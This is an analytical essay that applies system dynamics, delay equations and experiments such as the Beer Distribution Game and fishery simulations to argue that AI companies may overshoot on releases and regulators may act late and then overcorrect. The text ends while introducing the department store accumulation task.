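# Delayed harm signals and systematic misjudgment in AI deployment decisions

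## How delays and accumulations lead to overshoot

A company that releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides who can use it and when. Some harms appear within hours, but others take months or years, and by then many more people may be using the system than when the harm began. The company and any regulator therefore have to choose the next step before they know the full effects of the last one.

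Warehouse managers, central bankers and people adjusting a shower all make decisions whose effects arrive late. Researchers have studied such decisions for decades, often within system dynamics, a field that models how quantities build up, drain away and act on one another. The best-known error is overshoot, which means going too far because the effects of earlier actions have not yet arrived. Companies and regulators may make the same error with AI, but that conclusion rests on several separate claims, some about people and some about AI, and stating them requires a few terms.

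### Stocks, flows and the supply line

A *stock* is a quantity that builds up or drains over time, such as the water in a tub or the number of people a product has harmed. A *flow* is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock, such as litres per minute or new cases per month. A stock rises whenever the inflow exceeds the outflow, even while the inflow is falling. If ten litres a minute run into a tub and five drain away, the tub keeps filling after someone turns the tap down to seven. Many harms have almost no outflow. Nobody can make a leaked medical record private again, so slowing the leaks slows the growth of the stock of leaked records but doesn't shrink it.

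*Exposure* means how many people use a system, and for how long. A company controls exposure when it decides on a release, but it can influence harm only indirectly. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), an MIT working paper that *Management Science* published in 1989, describes the general form of this problem. A manager wants to keep a stock near a target but can change it only through the inflow. The effects of past actions that have not yet arrived form a second stock, called the *supply line*. For a retailer, the supply line is goods on order. A retailer who wants 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier who takes six weeks to deliver must have 6,000 on order at any moment.

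Sterman shows why the supply line matters by applying one rule to two tasks. Someone hammering a nail checks whether the head stands above the board, strikes if it does, and checks again. The rule works well because each blow takes effect at once and the nail does not climb back out. A hungry diner who follows the same rule in a restaurant orders dinner, then orders another each time the waiter passes and the diner is still hungry, stopping only when the first dish arrives. By then, several more dinners are on their way. The diner measured hunger correctly every time but failed to account for the meals already ordered.

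Sterman concedes that hardly anyone in a restaurant forgets the food they have already ordered, but people do make this kind of mistake when the supply line is out of sight. A cook who turns off an electric burner when the food is done will often overcook it, because heat stored in the coil keeps flowing into the pot. Sterman thought it incredible that a business manager would simply forget goods on order. The problem in business is that the supply line is spread over many competitors, each of whom knows little about what the others have begun. Sterman lists commercial construction and electronic components among the unstable markets with both long delays and this kind of ignorance. This problem applies fairly directly to AI. Several companies release comparable systems to overlapping groups of users, so even a company that carefully counted its own delayed effects would not know the total.

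*Overshoot* means going past the level one would have chosen after accounting for delayed effects. Resilience's *Facing the Limits to Growth* gives two everyday examples: standing up too fast and losing balance, and turning the hot tap too far and getting scalded. In *A Synopsis* of their book *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows name three causes that they find in every overshoot: something is growing or changing fast, there is a limit beyond which it cannot safely go, and there is a delay or mistake in perceiving the limit and responding to it. The delay may come from inattention, faulty data, a false theory of how the system responds, deliberate deception, or momentum. The list is useful even to readers who doubt their forecasts for the world economy. All three causes are necessary, so removing any one of them prevents overshoot. Use of an AI system will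 not overshoot if it grows slowly, if the system does no serious harm at any scale, or if the harm shows immediately.

For an AI release, the supply line is *committed harm*, meaning harm that past exposure will cause but that has not yet appeared. Unlike the diner, who can count the dinners already ordered, a company has to estimate committed harm from the rate at which exposure causes harm and the time this takes, and it may not know these numbers.

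The definition of overshoot also excludes cases where a company foresees the later harm, takes it into account, and releases the system anyway because it considers the profit worth it. Others may condemn that choice, but it is a problem of incentives, and better information about delays would not change it.

### Three lags between a release and its correction

The time between an AI release and its correction has three parts. *Harm latency* is the time from exposure to a system until the harm it causes appears. *Detection lag* is the time from when the harm appears until someone who can act knows of it and its cause. *Response lag* is the time from that discovery until a measure takes effect.

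A student who has a chatbot do most of a year's coursework may not discover how little they learned until the final exam. That year is the latency, and no survey during it could have counted the failed exam, because it had not happened yet. If the school then takes two more years to notice that results have dropped and to rule out other explanations, those years are the detection lag. If it spends a further year rewriting the rules on coursework, that year is the response lag.

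Detection can be slow even when the effect is already present and large. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where mobile robots take over internal transport while workers continue picking, packing and checking. Employment statistics record whether a worker has a job, but generally not changes in tasks, pace or hours, so the official figures can stay flat while working life changes. Some researchers try to shorten this lag by analyzing what users write. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes an automated method for sorting large numbers of social media posts about AI. The method detected surges of complaints after particular product releases and platform events, including posts about the security of AI agents and grief over AI companions. Such a method can provide a signal as soon as people begin describing their experiences,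 well before results from a formal study would be available. It does not reduce latency, because people do not post about harm they have not yet noticed.

The response lag is easy to underestimate. Liu sensibly proposes counting it as over only when someone changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, triggers a funded scheme or delivers actual support, and not when there is only a public statement or a preliminary consultation. For measuring harm, even a change to an enforceable obligation is too early an endpoint if the obligation takes effect later. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act applies generally from August 2026, but by Liu's account its core requirements for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 for one group of systems and in August 2028 for another.

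Liu divides the delay differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lags. The distributive lag is the wait until support reaches the affected workers or regions. The observational lag covers all the time until effects become reliably visible, so it combines latency and detection. It is more useful here to separate the two, because spending on monitoring can shorten the detection lag but not the latency. The lags can also overlap, which makes the total delay shorter than their sum. For example, a regulator can draft a rule while the evidence is still coming in.

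Someone who restricts a system will see the benefit only after another latency period and detection lag. In the meantime, cases of harm from past exposure will keep arriving, so the restriction will look like a failure to an impatient observer.

### The argument

Put together, these ideas yield an argument about AI with four premises.

1. People who control systems with delays and accumulations err in a regular way.
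2. Experience and expertise do not remove the error.
3. The release of AI is a system of this kind.
4. Monitoring and staged release do not close the gap.

Therefore AI companies will release too much, and regulators will act late and then too strongly.

People who manage systems with delays and accumulations tend to err in a consistent direction, whereas confusion alone would lead some to release too much and others too little. Sterman uses the term *misperception of feedback* for ignoring delays, accumulations and the effects of one's own actions when controlling a system. Someone who ignores the supply line tends to do too much. A related weakness, *stock-flow failure*, is the failure to infer how a stock changes from its inflow and outflow, as when someone takes a fall in new cases for a fall in the number of people harmed.

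Experienced professionals might not make an error that is well documented in the laboratory. Cooks learn to allow for the delay in an electric burner because a burnt dinner follows the mistake within minutes and has an obvious cause. A company that discovers a release's late harms only after three more releases gets much worse feedback, and whether practice still helps under those conditions would have to be studied in people who have had it.

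The overshoot argument applies to AI harms that appear slowly while use of the system grows fast, and someone still has to show that such harms exist and matter. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that insults its users, because everyone sees the effect immediately and the company can fix it the same day. The standard remedy is *staged release*, which means giving access to a system in steps, each meant to yield evidence before the next. This would defeat the argument if the stages were long enough for late harms to appear before the next expansion, or if early signs predicted those harms well enough.

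The conclusion contains two predictions, and either could be right without the other. The first is that companies would overshoot by expanding exposure while the harm from earlier exposure is still on its way. The second is that regulators would start late and then *overcorrect*, responding more strongly or for longer than the harm warrants, often because earlier measures have not yet shown their effect. The Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its consequences, explains the late start without the psychology of misjudgment, but the prediction of overcorrection depends on that psychology.

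In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) makes a closely related argument. Drawing on Sterman and Meadows, Paz argues that harm from AI is often delayed and amplified by feedback, and that a regulation's most significant effects may also appear long after it comes into force. Paz therefore recommends that regulators test rules in simulation and then revise them. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure any lag or study how people make decisions. It strengthens the case that AI belongs to this class but doesn't support the rest of the argument here. Paz also expects regulated companies to adapt and shift harm elsewhere, which would disrupt a regulator's plans even without delays.

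### What doubling does to a delay

Suppose, for example, that use of a system doubles every 6 months, and that exposure above some "safe level" would eventually cause more harm than the company or the public would accept. Suppose also that the latency is 12 months, the detection lag 3 months and the response lag 3 months, for a total delay of 18 months.

If exposure doubles every six months and the first excess harm appears 12 months after exposure passes the safe level, exposure is already four times the safe level when the harm appears. Someone who can act learns of the harm and its cause three months later. By the time a measure takes effect, at month 18, exposure is eight times the safe level. In general, the ratio of exposure to the safe level when a measure takes effect is 2 raised to the power of the total lag divided by the doubling time.

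Now suppose the measure is the most drastic one possible and stops all use that day. If harm is proportional to exposure and appears exactly 12 months after it, the harm visible at month 18 comes from exposure up to month 6. Use doubled twice between those months, so exposure up to month 6 is a quarter of the total, and only 25% of the eventual harm is visible when use stops. The other 75% is committed harm, so the visible total will quadruple even though use has stopped.

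The monthly figures are just as misleading. New cases keep rising for a year after the ban, reach four times their level on the day it took effect, and then drop to zero. A regulator who judged the ban by new cases would think it was failing throughout that year. If the regulator instead froze exposure at its current level, new cases would rise to the same peak and stay there.

| Use doubles every | Exposure when a measure takes effect (total lag 18 months) | Share of eventual harm visible when release stops (latency 12 months) |
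|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64 times the safe level | 6% |
| 6 months | 8 times | 25% |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 50% |
| 24 months | 1.7 times | 71% |

Growth matters at least as much as delay here, because the result depends only on the ratio of the two. A technology that spreads over decades can have a latency of a year and cause little trouble. The example also shows the limits of fast monitoring and regulation. Even if the detection and response lags were both zero, exposure would still reach four times the safe level before the first excess harm appeared. That is half the overshoot of the original case, which is a worthwhile reduction. To do better, the company would have to grow more slowly or act on a forecast.

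Several of the example's assumptions exaggerate the overshoot. No product's use keeps doubling forever. If use grew by a constant number of people each month, again reaching twice the safe level at month 6, it would be four times that level at month 18 instead of eight. Real harms also don't all take exactly 12 months to appear. Some users show harm earlier, and their cases are a warning to anyone able to recognise them as the first of many. However, the example could also understate the overshoot, because it assumes that people connect the harm with its cause within three months, which would be quick for a diffuse effect on learning or mental health.

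### The simplest equation

The company in the example did nothing until the lag had run out. Most controllers act all the time, on old information, and there is a simple equation for them:

dx/dt = −k x(t − T)

Here x is the distance from the target, k is the strength of the response and T is the delay. The current rate of correction depends on the distance from the target a time T earlier. For example, a person in a shower turns the tap at a speed proportional to how far the water feels from the right temperature, but that water left the tap some seconds earlier.

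Whether the controller overshoots, and how far, depends on the product kT, the amount of correction applied per unit of perceived distance before any result arrives. Suppose the setting has been 10 degrees too cold for a while. If kT is 0.25, the bather has removed a quarter of the error when the first warmer water arrives, then eases off and approaches the right temperature from below. If kT is 1, the tap reaches the right setting after one delay, but the water still feels cold, so the bather keeps turning for a second delay and ends up 5 degrees too hot. The tap then swings back and forth, and each swing is a little less than half the size of the one before. If kT is 2, the tap passes the right setting halfway through the first delay and turns back only at 15 degrees too hot, which is worse than the original error, and the next swing is larger still.

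*On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) uses elementary mathematics to derive the two exact boundaries between these kinds of behaviour. The lower one is at kT = 1/e, about 0.37. For the error to fade without oscillating, it must shrink at some steady proportional rate r. An error shrinking at that rate was larger a time T ago by a factor of e^(rT), so the controller, who sees the old error, responds too strongly by the same factor. A steady decline therefore requires r = k e^(rT) or, writing u for rT, kT = u e^(−u). The right-hand side is never more than 1/e, which it reaches at u = 1. When kT exceeds 1/e, no steady rate satisfies the equation, and the response to the old error always carries the correction past the target.

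The upper boundary for kT is π/2, about 1.57, the value at which the oscillation neither grows nor dies away. In such a steady oscillation, when the system crosses its target, the controller is still responding to the largest error of the last swing, so it pushes hardest when no push is needed. The push stops one delay later, when the controller registers the crossing, and the system then turns round. Moving from target to turning point takes a quarter of a full swing, so a full swing takes four delays, or 4T. A regular swing of that length and of height A crosses its target at a speed of πA/2T, while the controller supplies a speed of kA. These are equal when kT equals π/2. With a weaker response the oscillation dies away, and with a stronger one it grows. Jadlovská (2014), in *Application of Lambert W Function in Oscillation Theory*, reaches the same classification by another route, including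 the constant oscillation at exactly π/2.

Plant roots are a good example. The roots of *Arabidopsis* sense gravity within about a minute but take about two hours to set up the chemical difference that bends them back towards the vertical, and on a plate of agar they grow in waves. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto, 2026) applied the delay equation to these roots, with a response that levels off at large angles so that the swings settle at a fixed size instead of growing without limit. The wavelength in photographs of real roots matched the distance a root would grow in four delays at an estimated growth speed. By the same rule, a regulator with a total lag of 18 months would swing from strict to lax and back every six years. That figure is unreliable because legislatures do not respond proportionally, but it suggests how slowly such an oscillation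 would unfold and how easily people living through it might mistake each phase for a change in political mood.

Real delays are also less regular than the fixed delay T. If the delay or the strength of the response varies over time, the bound that guarantees a return to the target falls slightly, from π/2 to 3/2. Stavroulakis and Braverman (2020) extended this classical result to very irregular cases in *Stability and oscillation of linear delay differential equations*. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, considers responses that draw on a whole range of past moments. When the delays follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long, oscillation begins once k times the average delay exceeds 1/4, a lower threshold than for a fixed delay. However, the equation then becomes that of a damped spring, so the oscillation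 dies out however strong the response. Harms that partly appear early are therefore easier to control than harms that all arrive together.

### What the mathematics does not show

This does not prove that anyone will overshoot, because the equation describes a controller who responds only to the old error, which is the diner's policy in continuous form. A better policy is to add the current distance from the target to the corrections already made that have not yet taken effect, and respond to the sum. The sum is how far the system will be from the target once everything in the supply line has arrived. Engineers call this method predictor feedback. *Extremum Seeking Control* (2026) gives its standard form, in which the rule explicitly includes the integral of past control actions over one delay length. Once the first action arrives, after one delay, the system behaves as though there were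 no delay, and the controller can respond as strongly as before without causing oscillation. Sterman found the same in simulations of a supply chain, where the best rule counted the full supply line and could therefore correct the whole shortfall at once.

According to *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), prediction requires accurate knowledge of both the delay and how the system behaves, and a wrong estimate of either feeds back into the control as a disturbance. Central banks know their delay fairly well. In *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation*, Batini and Nelson (2001) used British and American data from 1953 to 2001 to confirm that monetary policy takes over a year to have its greatest effect on inflation. A company releasing a new kind of AI system has no comparable record of how long harms take to appear, and it may not know to expect some of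 them.

People may therefore overshoot because they fail to use information about delayed effects or because they don't have it. Only the failure to use it is a misjudgment in the sense of the argument, and training or better procedures would help only in that case. People who lack the information can still avoid overshoot by acting cautiously. A controller who knows only that the delay is probably no longer than two years can choose a response gentle enough to keep kT small, and a company can spread its expansion over much longer than two years. Both will take longer to reach their targets, and the company may also lose market share.

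The argument therefore needs evidence of how people behave when they can count the supply line. Sterman's players could, because they wrote down every order they placed, yet on average they behaved as if only about a third of their outstanding orders existed.

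## Experiments on controlling a system with delays

Those players took part in the Beer Distribution Game, a board game that MIT developed to introduce management students to economic dynamics. By 1987 thousands of people had played it, from high school students to chief executives. The game tests the first premise of the argument about AI, that people who control systems with delays err systematically.

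### The beer distribution game

In a board game, four players run the supply chain of one brewery. Customers buy beer from a retailer, the retailer buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Pennies on the board stand for cases of beer. Each week the players fill as many of the orders in front of them as they can. Their only decision is how much to order from their supplier or, for the factory player, how much to brew.

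Beer arrives at least four weeks after a player orders it, or three for the factory, because both orders and shipments take time to travel. The wait is longer if the supplier has run out. Players pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and $1 a week for each case in their backlog of unfilled orders. Each player puts $1 into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the pot. Players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

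The game begins in balance, with everyone holding 12 cases and four cases a week passing through every stage. In week 5 customers start buying eight cases a week, and they continue to do so until the end. This is the only outside change to the system. The leader says that the game will last 50 weeks but stops it after about 36, so that players don't run down their stock as the end approaches.

Some extra ordering makes sense after the jump in demand, but the amount and duration matter. If a retailer noticed the jump at once and doubled its weekly order to eight cases, it would still send out eight cases a week and receive only four for the next four weeks. Its stock of 12 would become a backlog of four. To rebuild the stock, the retailer would have to order more than eight cases a week for a while.

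Sterman had the records of 48 games, played over four years, and kept the 11 whose bookkeeping was sound. That left 44 players, a mixture of MIT students and business executives. The selection probably flatters them, because the games with the wildest swings and highest costs also tended to have the most accounting errors. The averages for the 11 games were:

| | Peak orders (cases a week) | Week of the peak | Cost | Benchmark cost |
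|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 5 | | |
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | $380 | $54 |

Customers raised their orders by four cases a week, and by the time the increase reached the factory it had grown to 28. Stocks ran down first at the retailer and then further up the chain, and the players responded by ordering more. Backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases between weeks 20 and 25. When the beer arrived, stocks climbed within a few weeks to an average peak of 40 cases, more than three times their starting level, and orders collapsed. A full cycle took about 21 weeks, although customer orders had not changed since week 5.

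The average team spent $2,028, ten times the benchmark of $204. The system is too complex to calculate the best possible play, so Sterman simulated the game with many settings of a simple ordering rule and used the lowest cost as the benchmark. The comparison is a little harsh, because although the rule used only information available to the players, Sterman chose its settings knowing when demand would jump. The tenfold difference therefore matters less than the similarity between the games. All of them oscillated, and in nearly all of them the oscillations spread in the same order, from the retailer up the supply chain.

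### The ordering rule

The rule also serves as a model of what the players did. It sets each week's orders as follows:

orders = max(0, L + α(S* − S) + αβ(Q* − Q))

L is the demand the player expects, and ordering that much keeps the stock steady by replacing what goes out. S is the current stock minus any backlog, and S* is the stock the player wants, so the second term adds a fraction α of the shortfall to each week's order. Q is the supply line, meaning the beer already on its way, and Q* is the supply line the player thinks necessary. The third term lowers orders when Q is greater than Q*. Orders cannot fall below zero, because players cannot return beer.

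The key parameter, β, is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. Suppose a player is ten cases short and has already ordered ten extra. A player with a β of 1 orders nothing more to cover the shortage, while one with a β of 0 ignores the earlier order and orders towards the full shortage again. Sterman fitted the rule to each player's orders and found an average β of 0.34, at which the player acts as though still 6.6 cases short, whereas the best value was 1. Only five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of the supply line into account, and for nine of them the estimate was exactly zero.

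Estimates for single players are rough because each rests on about 30 weekly orders. But on average the rule explained 71% of the variation in what people ordered, which is a lot for a formula with four adjustable numbers. Players could fit the rule without calculating it, as long as they felt some pressure to order when stock was low and rather little pressure to stop when beer was on the way.

The players' average α was 0.26, so in a typical week they ordered only about a quarter of the shortfall they perceived. Under the best rule, they would have ordered all of it. Despite this caution, they overshot because they kept ordering to cover a shortfall that their earlier orders had already covered.

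Two factory players show how much β matters. The factory player on the Grizzly team had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week and emptied the factory's stock, the player ordered about two-thirds of the missing amount in each of the three weeks before any of the new beer arrived, for a total of nearly twice what was needed. In the delay equation, kT was about 1.95, which is in the range where swings grow. Factory orders peaked at 50 cases, and stock later reached 69, by which time the distributor was ordering about five a week. The factory player on the Suds team faced larger orders from the distributor, up to 50 cases a week, but counted the whole supply line, cut orders before the backlog peaked, and passed on a slightly smaller swing than the one that came in.

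Some over-ordering in real supply chains involves no misjudgment. Firms order in large batches to save on transport, stock up during promotions, and inflate their orders when a supplier is rationing goods among several customers. The beer game gives players little reason to do any of this. It has no promotions and no charge for placing an order, and each supplier has only one customer, so nobody gets a larger share by ordering more. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* offers a more charitable reading, in which the players used what they could see to settle on a rule that kept their own costs down and pushed costs onto people further up the chain. Even on that reading, they were not fully rational, because ignoring the supply line costs more than necessary.

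It is harder to establish whether managers do the same at work. In American industrial production from 1947 to 1987, output of materials fluctuated around its trend by about 10% and output of consumer goods by about 6%, with materials lagging by some months. Sterman points out that the beer game produces the same pattern. Batching and rationing would also produce it, so the resemblance does not establish the cause.

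### What the players blamed

Players were angry when the game ended, and many said they had felt helpless. The leader then asked them to sketch what the customers had been buying. Most drew a wave that rose from four cases a week to a peak of between 12 and 40, then fell to between 0 and 12. Factory players and distributors tended to draw the largest waves. Few people guessed that demand had been almost constant, and some refused to believe the real figures when they saw them. Hardly anyone suggested that the players themselves had caused the swings.

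Players at the top of the chain had some excuse, because the orders they received surged and collapsed and they couldn't know that a teammate had started the surge. Retailers didn't have this excuse, since they could see customers buying eight cases every week, yet their costs were still eight times the benchmark.

Because many players misdiagnosed the problem, they asked for better demand forecasts when questioned about how they could improve. Better forecasts would have helped somewhat, but a player who ignores the supply line will over-order even with a perfect forecast. A company releasing an AI system would make a similar mistake if it blamed a surge of reported harm on an unusual group of users and studied them more closely without changing the pace of expansion.

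### A single player who could see everything

Perhaps anyone would do badly in the beer game, because players have to decide under time pressure without knowing what customers will buy, what their teammates are planning or when a supplier will run out. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) removed most of these difficulties. Each player managed a simulated economy alone on a computer, with no time limit. The screen showed every quantity in the system, and players could call up a graph of the whole history. The only unknown was future demand from outside. The 49 players included MIT students, many trained in economics and control theory; professional economists and scientists; and executives with experience of investment decisions, among them several company presidents.

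Each player ran the industry that makes capital equipment, the machines that other industries use. This industry also has to make the machines it needs itself. Each turn represents two years, and 10% of the machines wear out per turn. At the start, manufacturers of consumer goods order 450 units a turn and the industry orders 50 for itself as replacements, which together match its capacity of 500. In the third turn, the manufacturers' orders rise to 500 and stay there. The player decides only how much new equipment to order. The score is the average gap between capacity and the production needed to meet demand. Lower scores are better, and excess capacity is penalized as much as an equal shortage.

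In the best possible response, capacity rises to about 630 to clear the backlog, then settles back, and the system is in balance again within five turns. This response scores 19, while the players averaged 591, or 31 times as high. Without one disastrous game, the average is still 432, about 23 times the optimum. The best player scored 78. Only four of the 49 players brought the system back into balance before the game ended.

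Sterman describes one game as typical. When demand rose, the player ordered 150 units. The industry had to build these machines itself, so the order added to the demand it was already failing to meet and widened the gap shown on the screen. The player ordered more. After year 10 the player began to cut back, but unfilled orders had been piling up, and by year 12 the industry needed to produce 1,590 units a turn to keep up. Capacity overtook demand soon after year 14 and kept climbing past 1,600 as orders placed years earlier arrived. A 10% rise in demand had led to more than a tripling of the industry's capacity. For the next 24 years the player ordered nothing and waited for the surplus to wear out, then let capacity fall too far, which started a second cycle.

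Sterman fitted an ordering rule of the same kind to these 49 games. In 27 of them, the response to the supply line was zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero. These players could see the supply line on the screen throughout, so missing data cannot explain why they ignored it.

The players also made the mistake of ordering as if their own orders did not affect demand. When Sterman ran the average player's rule in a version of the model where the industry's orders no longer added to demand, the rule worked well, restoring balance quickly and without oscillation. In the original game, one player went through more than 30 years of surplus, ordering nothing, until capacity had fallen to 570, not far above the 500 that outside customers wanted. The player then ordered 60 units to replace the machines about to wear out. That order raised total demand to 560 just as capacity fell to 510,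 and the shortage began again.

The experiment shows that complete information was not enough for capable people to control the system well. It does not show that the players were careless, and Sterman concedes that the best path is too difficult to compute and counterintuitive, since it requires people to stop ordering when the shortage looks worst. Because the scoring penalized surplus and shortage equally, the experiment also removes the suspicion that people over-ordered in the beer game merely because a missing case cost twice as much as a spare one.

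### Owners with no competitors

Competition is the usual explanation for overshoot in fisheries. If one crew leaves a fish in the sea, another will take it, so the crews buy more boats than the fish can support, even if they all understand the biology. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. AI companies in a race might overshoot in the same way, and then how people misjudge delays would hardly matter.

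Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, tested whether people would still overinvest in fishing fleets if they had no competitors. Eighty-three people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed an identical simulated stock that nobody had fished before. Each had exclusive rights to their stock, so any fish they left in the sea would still be theirs the next year. Their fleets still ended up with an average of 60% too much capacity, and the fish stock fell on average 15% below its best level.

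This mistake is easy to make with an untouched fish stock. The stock has built up over many years, so the first boats do very well, and a fleet that is very profitable in those early years can be much too large for what the stock can replace. The boats remain when catches fall. Moxnes names misperception of feedback as the likely explanation, and the caution is appropriate because eliminating competition does not by itself reveal which misunderstanding remained. But the experiment is strong evidence against the claim that competition is the whole explanation, since the owners had no competitors and most of them knew the trade.

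The 60% figure refers to the fleet and the 15% figure to the fish stock, which was depleted much less than the size of the fleet would suggest. Moxnes compares this mix of overcapacity and tough quotas to the experience of Norwegian and other fisheries over the preceding decades. An owner who has built too many boats can still leave some in port, though this costs money. Similarly, a company that has built data centres and hired staff for a billion users can decide to serve fewer, but it has a strong reason not to.

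People also make mistakes when the damage is already visible. *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* reports an earlier experiment by Moxnes, in which people set reindeer quotas for a district where overgrazing had severely depleted the lichen that the animals eat. Every participant allowed too much grazing. Moxnes attributes this mainly to static thinking, in which people treat the pasture as having a fixed relation to the herd and overlook that it builds up or runs down from year to year.

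In *The Tragedy of Overshoots*, Moxnes (2012) later drew the much broader conclusion that misperception at some level must be a major cause of any overshoot that was both undesired and avoidable. That is nearly true by definition if "avoidable" means avoidable by the person who made the decision. If it means avoidable by everyone acting together, the claim is doubtful, because fishing crews can knowingly ruin a shared stock. The experiments show that misperception is enough to cause overshoot, but not what share of real overshoots it causes. In a market with several competitors, misperception and a failure to act together may both contribute.

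### Varying the delay and the feedback

If delays cause the errors, longer delays should make them worse. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) varied the length of a delay separately from the strength of the feedback, or how much the players' actions changed the conditions they faced. Diehl and Sterman (1995) later pursued the same question in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*.

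The players adjusted a factory's production over 30 periods, trying to keep its inventory at zero while sales drifted randomly. Sales also depended partly on production. An extra unit of production raised sales by 0.3 or 0.6 units in some rounds, lowered them by the same amounts in others, and had no effect in one. The effect was immediate or delayed by two or four periods. Diehl told the players the conditions before each round. Thirteen MIT students began the experiment, and nine completed all 13 rounds.

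Diehl scored each round by dividing the lowest possible cost by the player's actual cost, so perfect play scored 1. The average score was 0.70 with no feedback, about 0.61 when the feedback strength was 0.3 in either direction, and about 0.48 when it was 0.6. Delay made almost no difference to the score. Rounds with feedback averaged 0.55 when the effect was immediate, 0.55 when it took two periods, and 0.53 when it took four.

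This is evidence against a simple story about delays, but weaker evidence than it seems. With nine players, the study could have detected only a large effect, and even the effect of positive feedback fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The delay was also in an unusual place, between production and its side effect on sales. In the beer game, the delay is between ordering beer and receiving it, so Diehl's players had no pending shipments to forget. The study does support the second lesson of the capital-investment game, that people adjust too little when their own actions change the problem. Players did this even though Diehl had told them how strong the effect would be.

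In 41% of the rounds, the players' costs came within 50% of the optimum, although in four rounds they were more than 100 times the optimum. The players also improved with practice.

### Fighting fires

In all these tasks except Diehl's, people mostly did too much. The delay has the opposite effect in firefighting. A chief who ignores it will send too few engines, because the fire keeps growing while they are on the road.

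The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied this situation for years with a computer simulation called NEWFIRE. The player is a fire chief who watches a map of a forest, divided into 324 squares, and sends out up to eight units. A spotter plane reports each fire immediately, but the units need time to reach it and more time to put it out. In early studies, people quickly learned to respond "rapidly and massively". They had far more trouble when their commands took effect only after an idle interval, or when reports from the units arrived late. In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder (2004) suggest that this is because players can watch the units travel and the fire spread but have to infer the other delays. Nobody can watch the delay between using an AI system and suffering harm from it either.

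To test whether people send the right number of units, Brehmer and Nählinder gave ten students a series of 28 fires. Some broke out close to the units and needed only one, while others broke out far away and needed four by the time help could arrive. The students sent an average of 4.2 units to the distant fires, which is almost exactly right, and 3.2 to the near ones, about three times as many as needed. They lost no more forest to the near fires than they had to. The extra units could be a mistake or a sensible margin of safety, depending on what an idle unit is worth, but the result shows that a delay can push people towards excessive caution as well as excessive risk.

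These students had also found a way around the problem. Before each fire began, they moved nearly all their units out from the base and spread them across the map. Any fire was then fairly close to a unit, so nobody had to work out how far it would spread during a long journey.

Brehmer and Nählinder prohibited this in a second experiment with 40 students, and also displayed the running cost and asked the students to keep it low. Performance got much worse, with fire reaching the base in about 11% of the trials, compared with fewer than 1% in the first experiment. With practice, the students increased their average first response from 1.6 units to 2.5, but they sent the same number whether the fire needed one unit or four. They were therefore sending too many units to the small fires and too few at first to the large ones. Perfect judgment would also have produced an average of 2.5 across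 the two kinds of fire, so the average alone would have suggested that the students had mastered the delay.

The better students sent more units sooner, but they were no more accurate than the others at telling the fires apart. When a problem grows while the response is on its way, a crude habit of acting early and in force can work better than a more measured one, even though it wastes effort on problems that would never have become serious.

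### Which error each task produced

The claim that "people overshoot" covers several mistakes that would not all respond to the same cure.

| Task | Main mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beer game (Sterman) | Counting about a third of the orders already on the way | Shortage, then a large surplus |
| Capital investment (Sterman) | Ignoring orders on the way, and missing that new orders add to demand | Capacity more than three times too high, then too low |
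| Fishery (Moxnes) | Building a fleet larger than the fish stock could support | 60% overcapacity, and 15% fewer fish than was best |
| Reindeer (Moxnes) | Treating a depleted pasture as if it did not change over time | Too much grazing |
| Production and sales (Diehl) | Adjusting too little to the effect of one's own actions | Higher costs, with no effect of delay found |
| Forest fires (Brehmer and Nählinder) | Sending about the same force to every fire | Too much for small fires, too little at first for large ones |

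The experiments support a weaker form of the first premise. People err in regular ways, but the direction of the error depends on the task. They keep ordering while they wait for something they want, such as beer or machines, and end up with too much. When a problem grows by itself during the delay, some respond too weakly and others learn to respond too strongly.

A company releasing an AI system does not quite fit the beer game. The players wanted beer and focused entirely on how much they had, whereas harm is a by-product of the company's pursuit of more users, and the company may not be watching it at all. The fishery is a closer match, because depletion is also a by-product of a profitable activity and the early returns look excellent. A regulator preparing a rule while a harm spreads is more like the fire chief, for whom a response out of proportion to the visible fire may be right.

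## Experiments on judging accumulation

Players in those tasks faced delays, accumulations and the effects of their own decisions at once, so it is hard to tell which of these caused their errors. Other experiments remove the delays and the decisions. Participants see the flows into and out of a stock and only have to say how the stock changes. Anyone following the spread of a harm has to make the same judgment, because reports usually give new cases and not the number of people affected.

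### The department store task

The best-known task is a puzzle about a department store, which Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave to nearly 900 students in various forms. The short form covers 12 minutes:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
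| People leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |

Participants were asked in which minute the most people entered the store, in which minute the most left, and when the most and the fewest people were in the store. They could also tick a box marked "Can't be determined".

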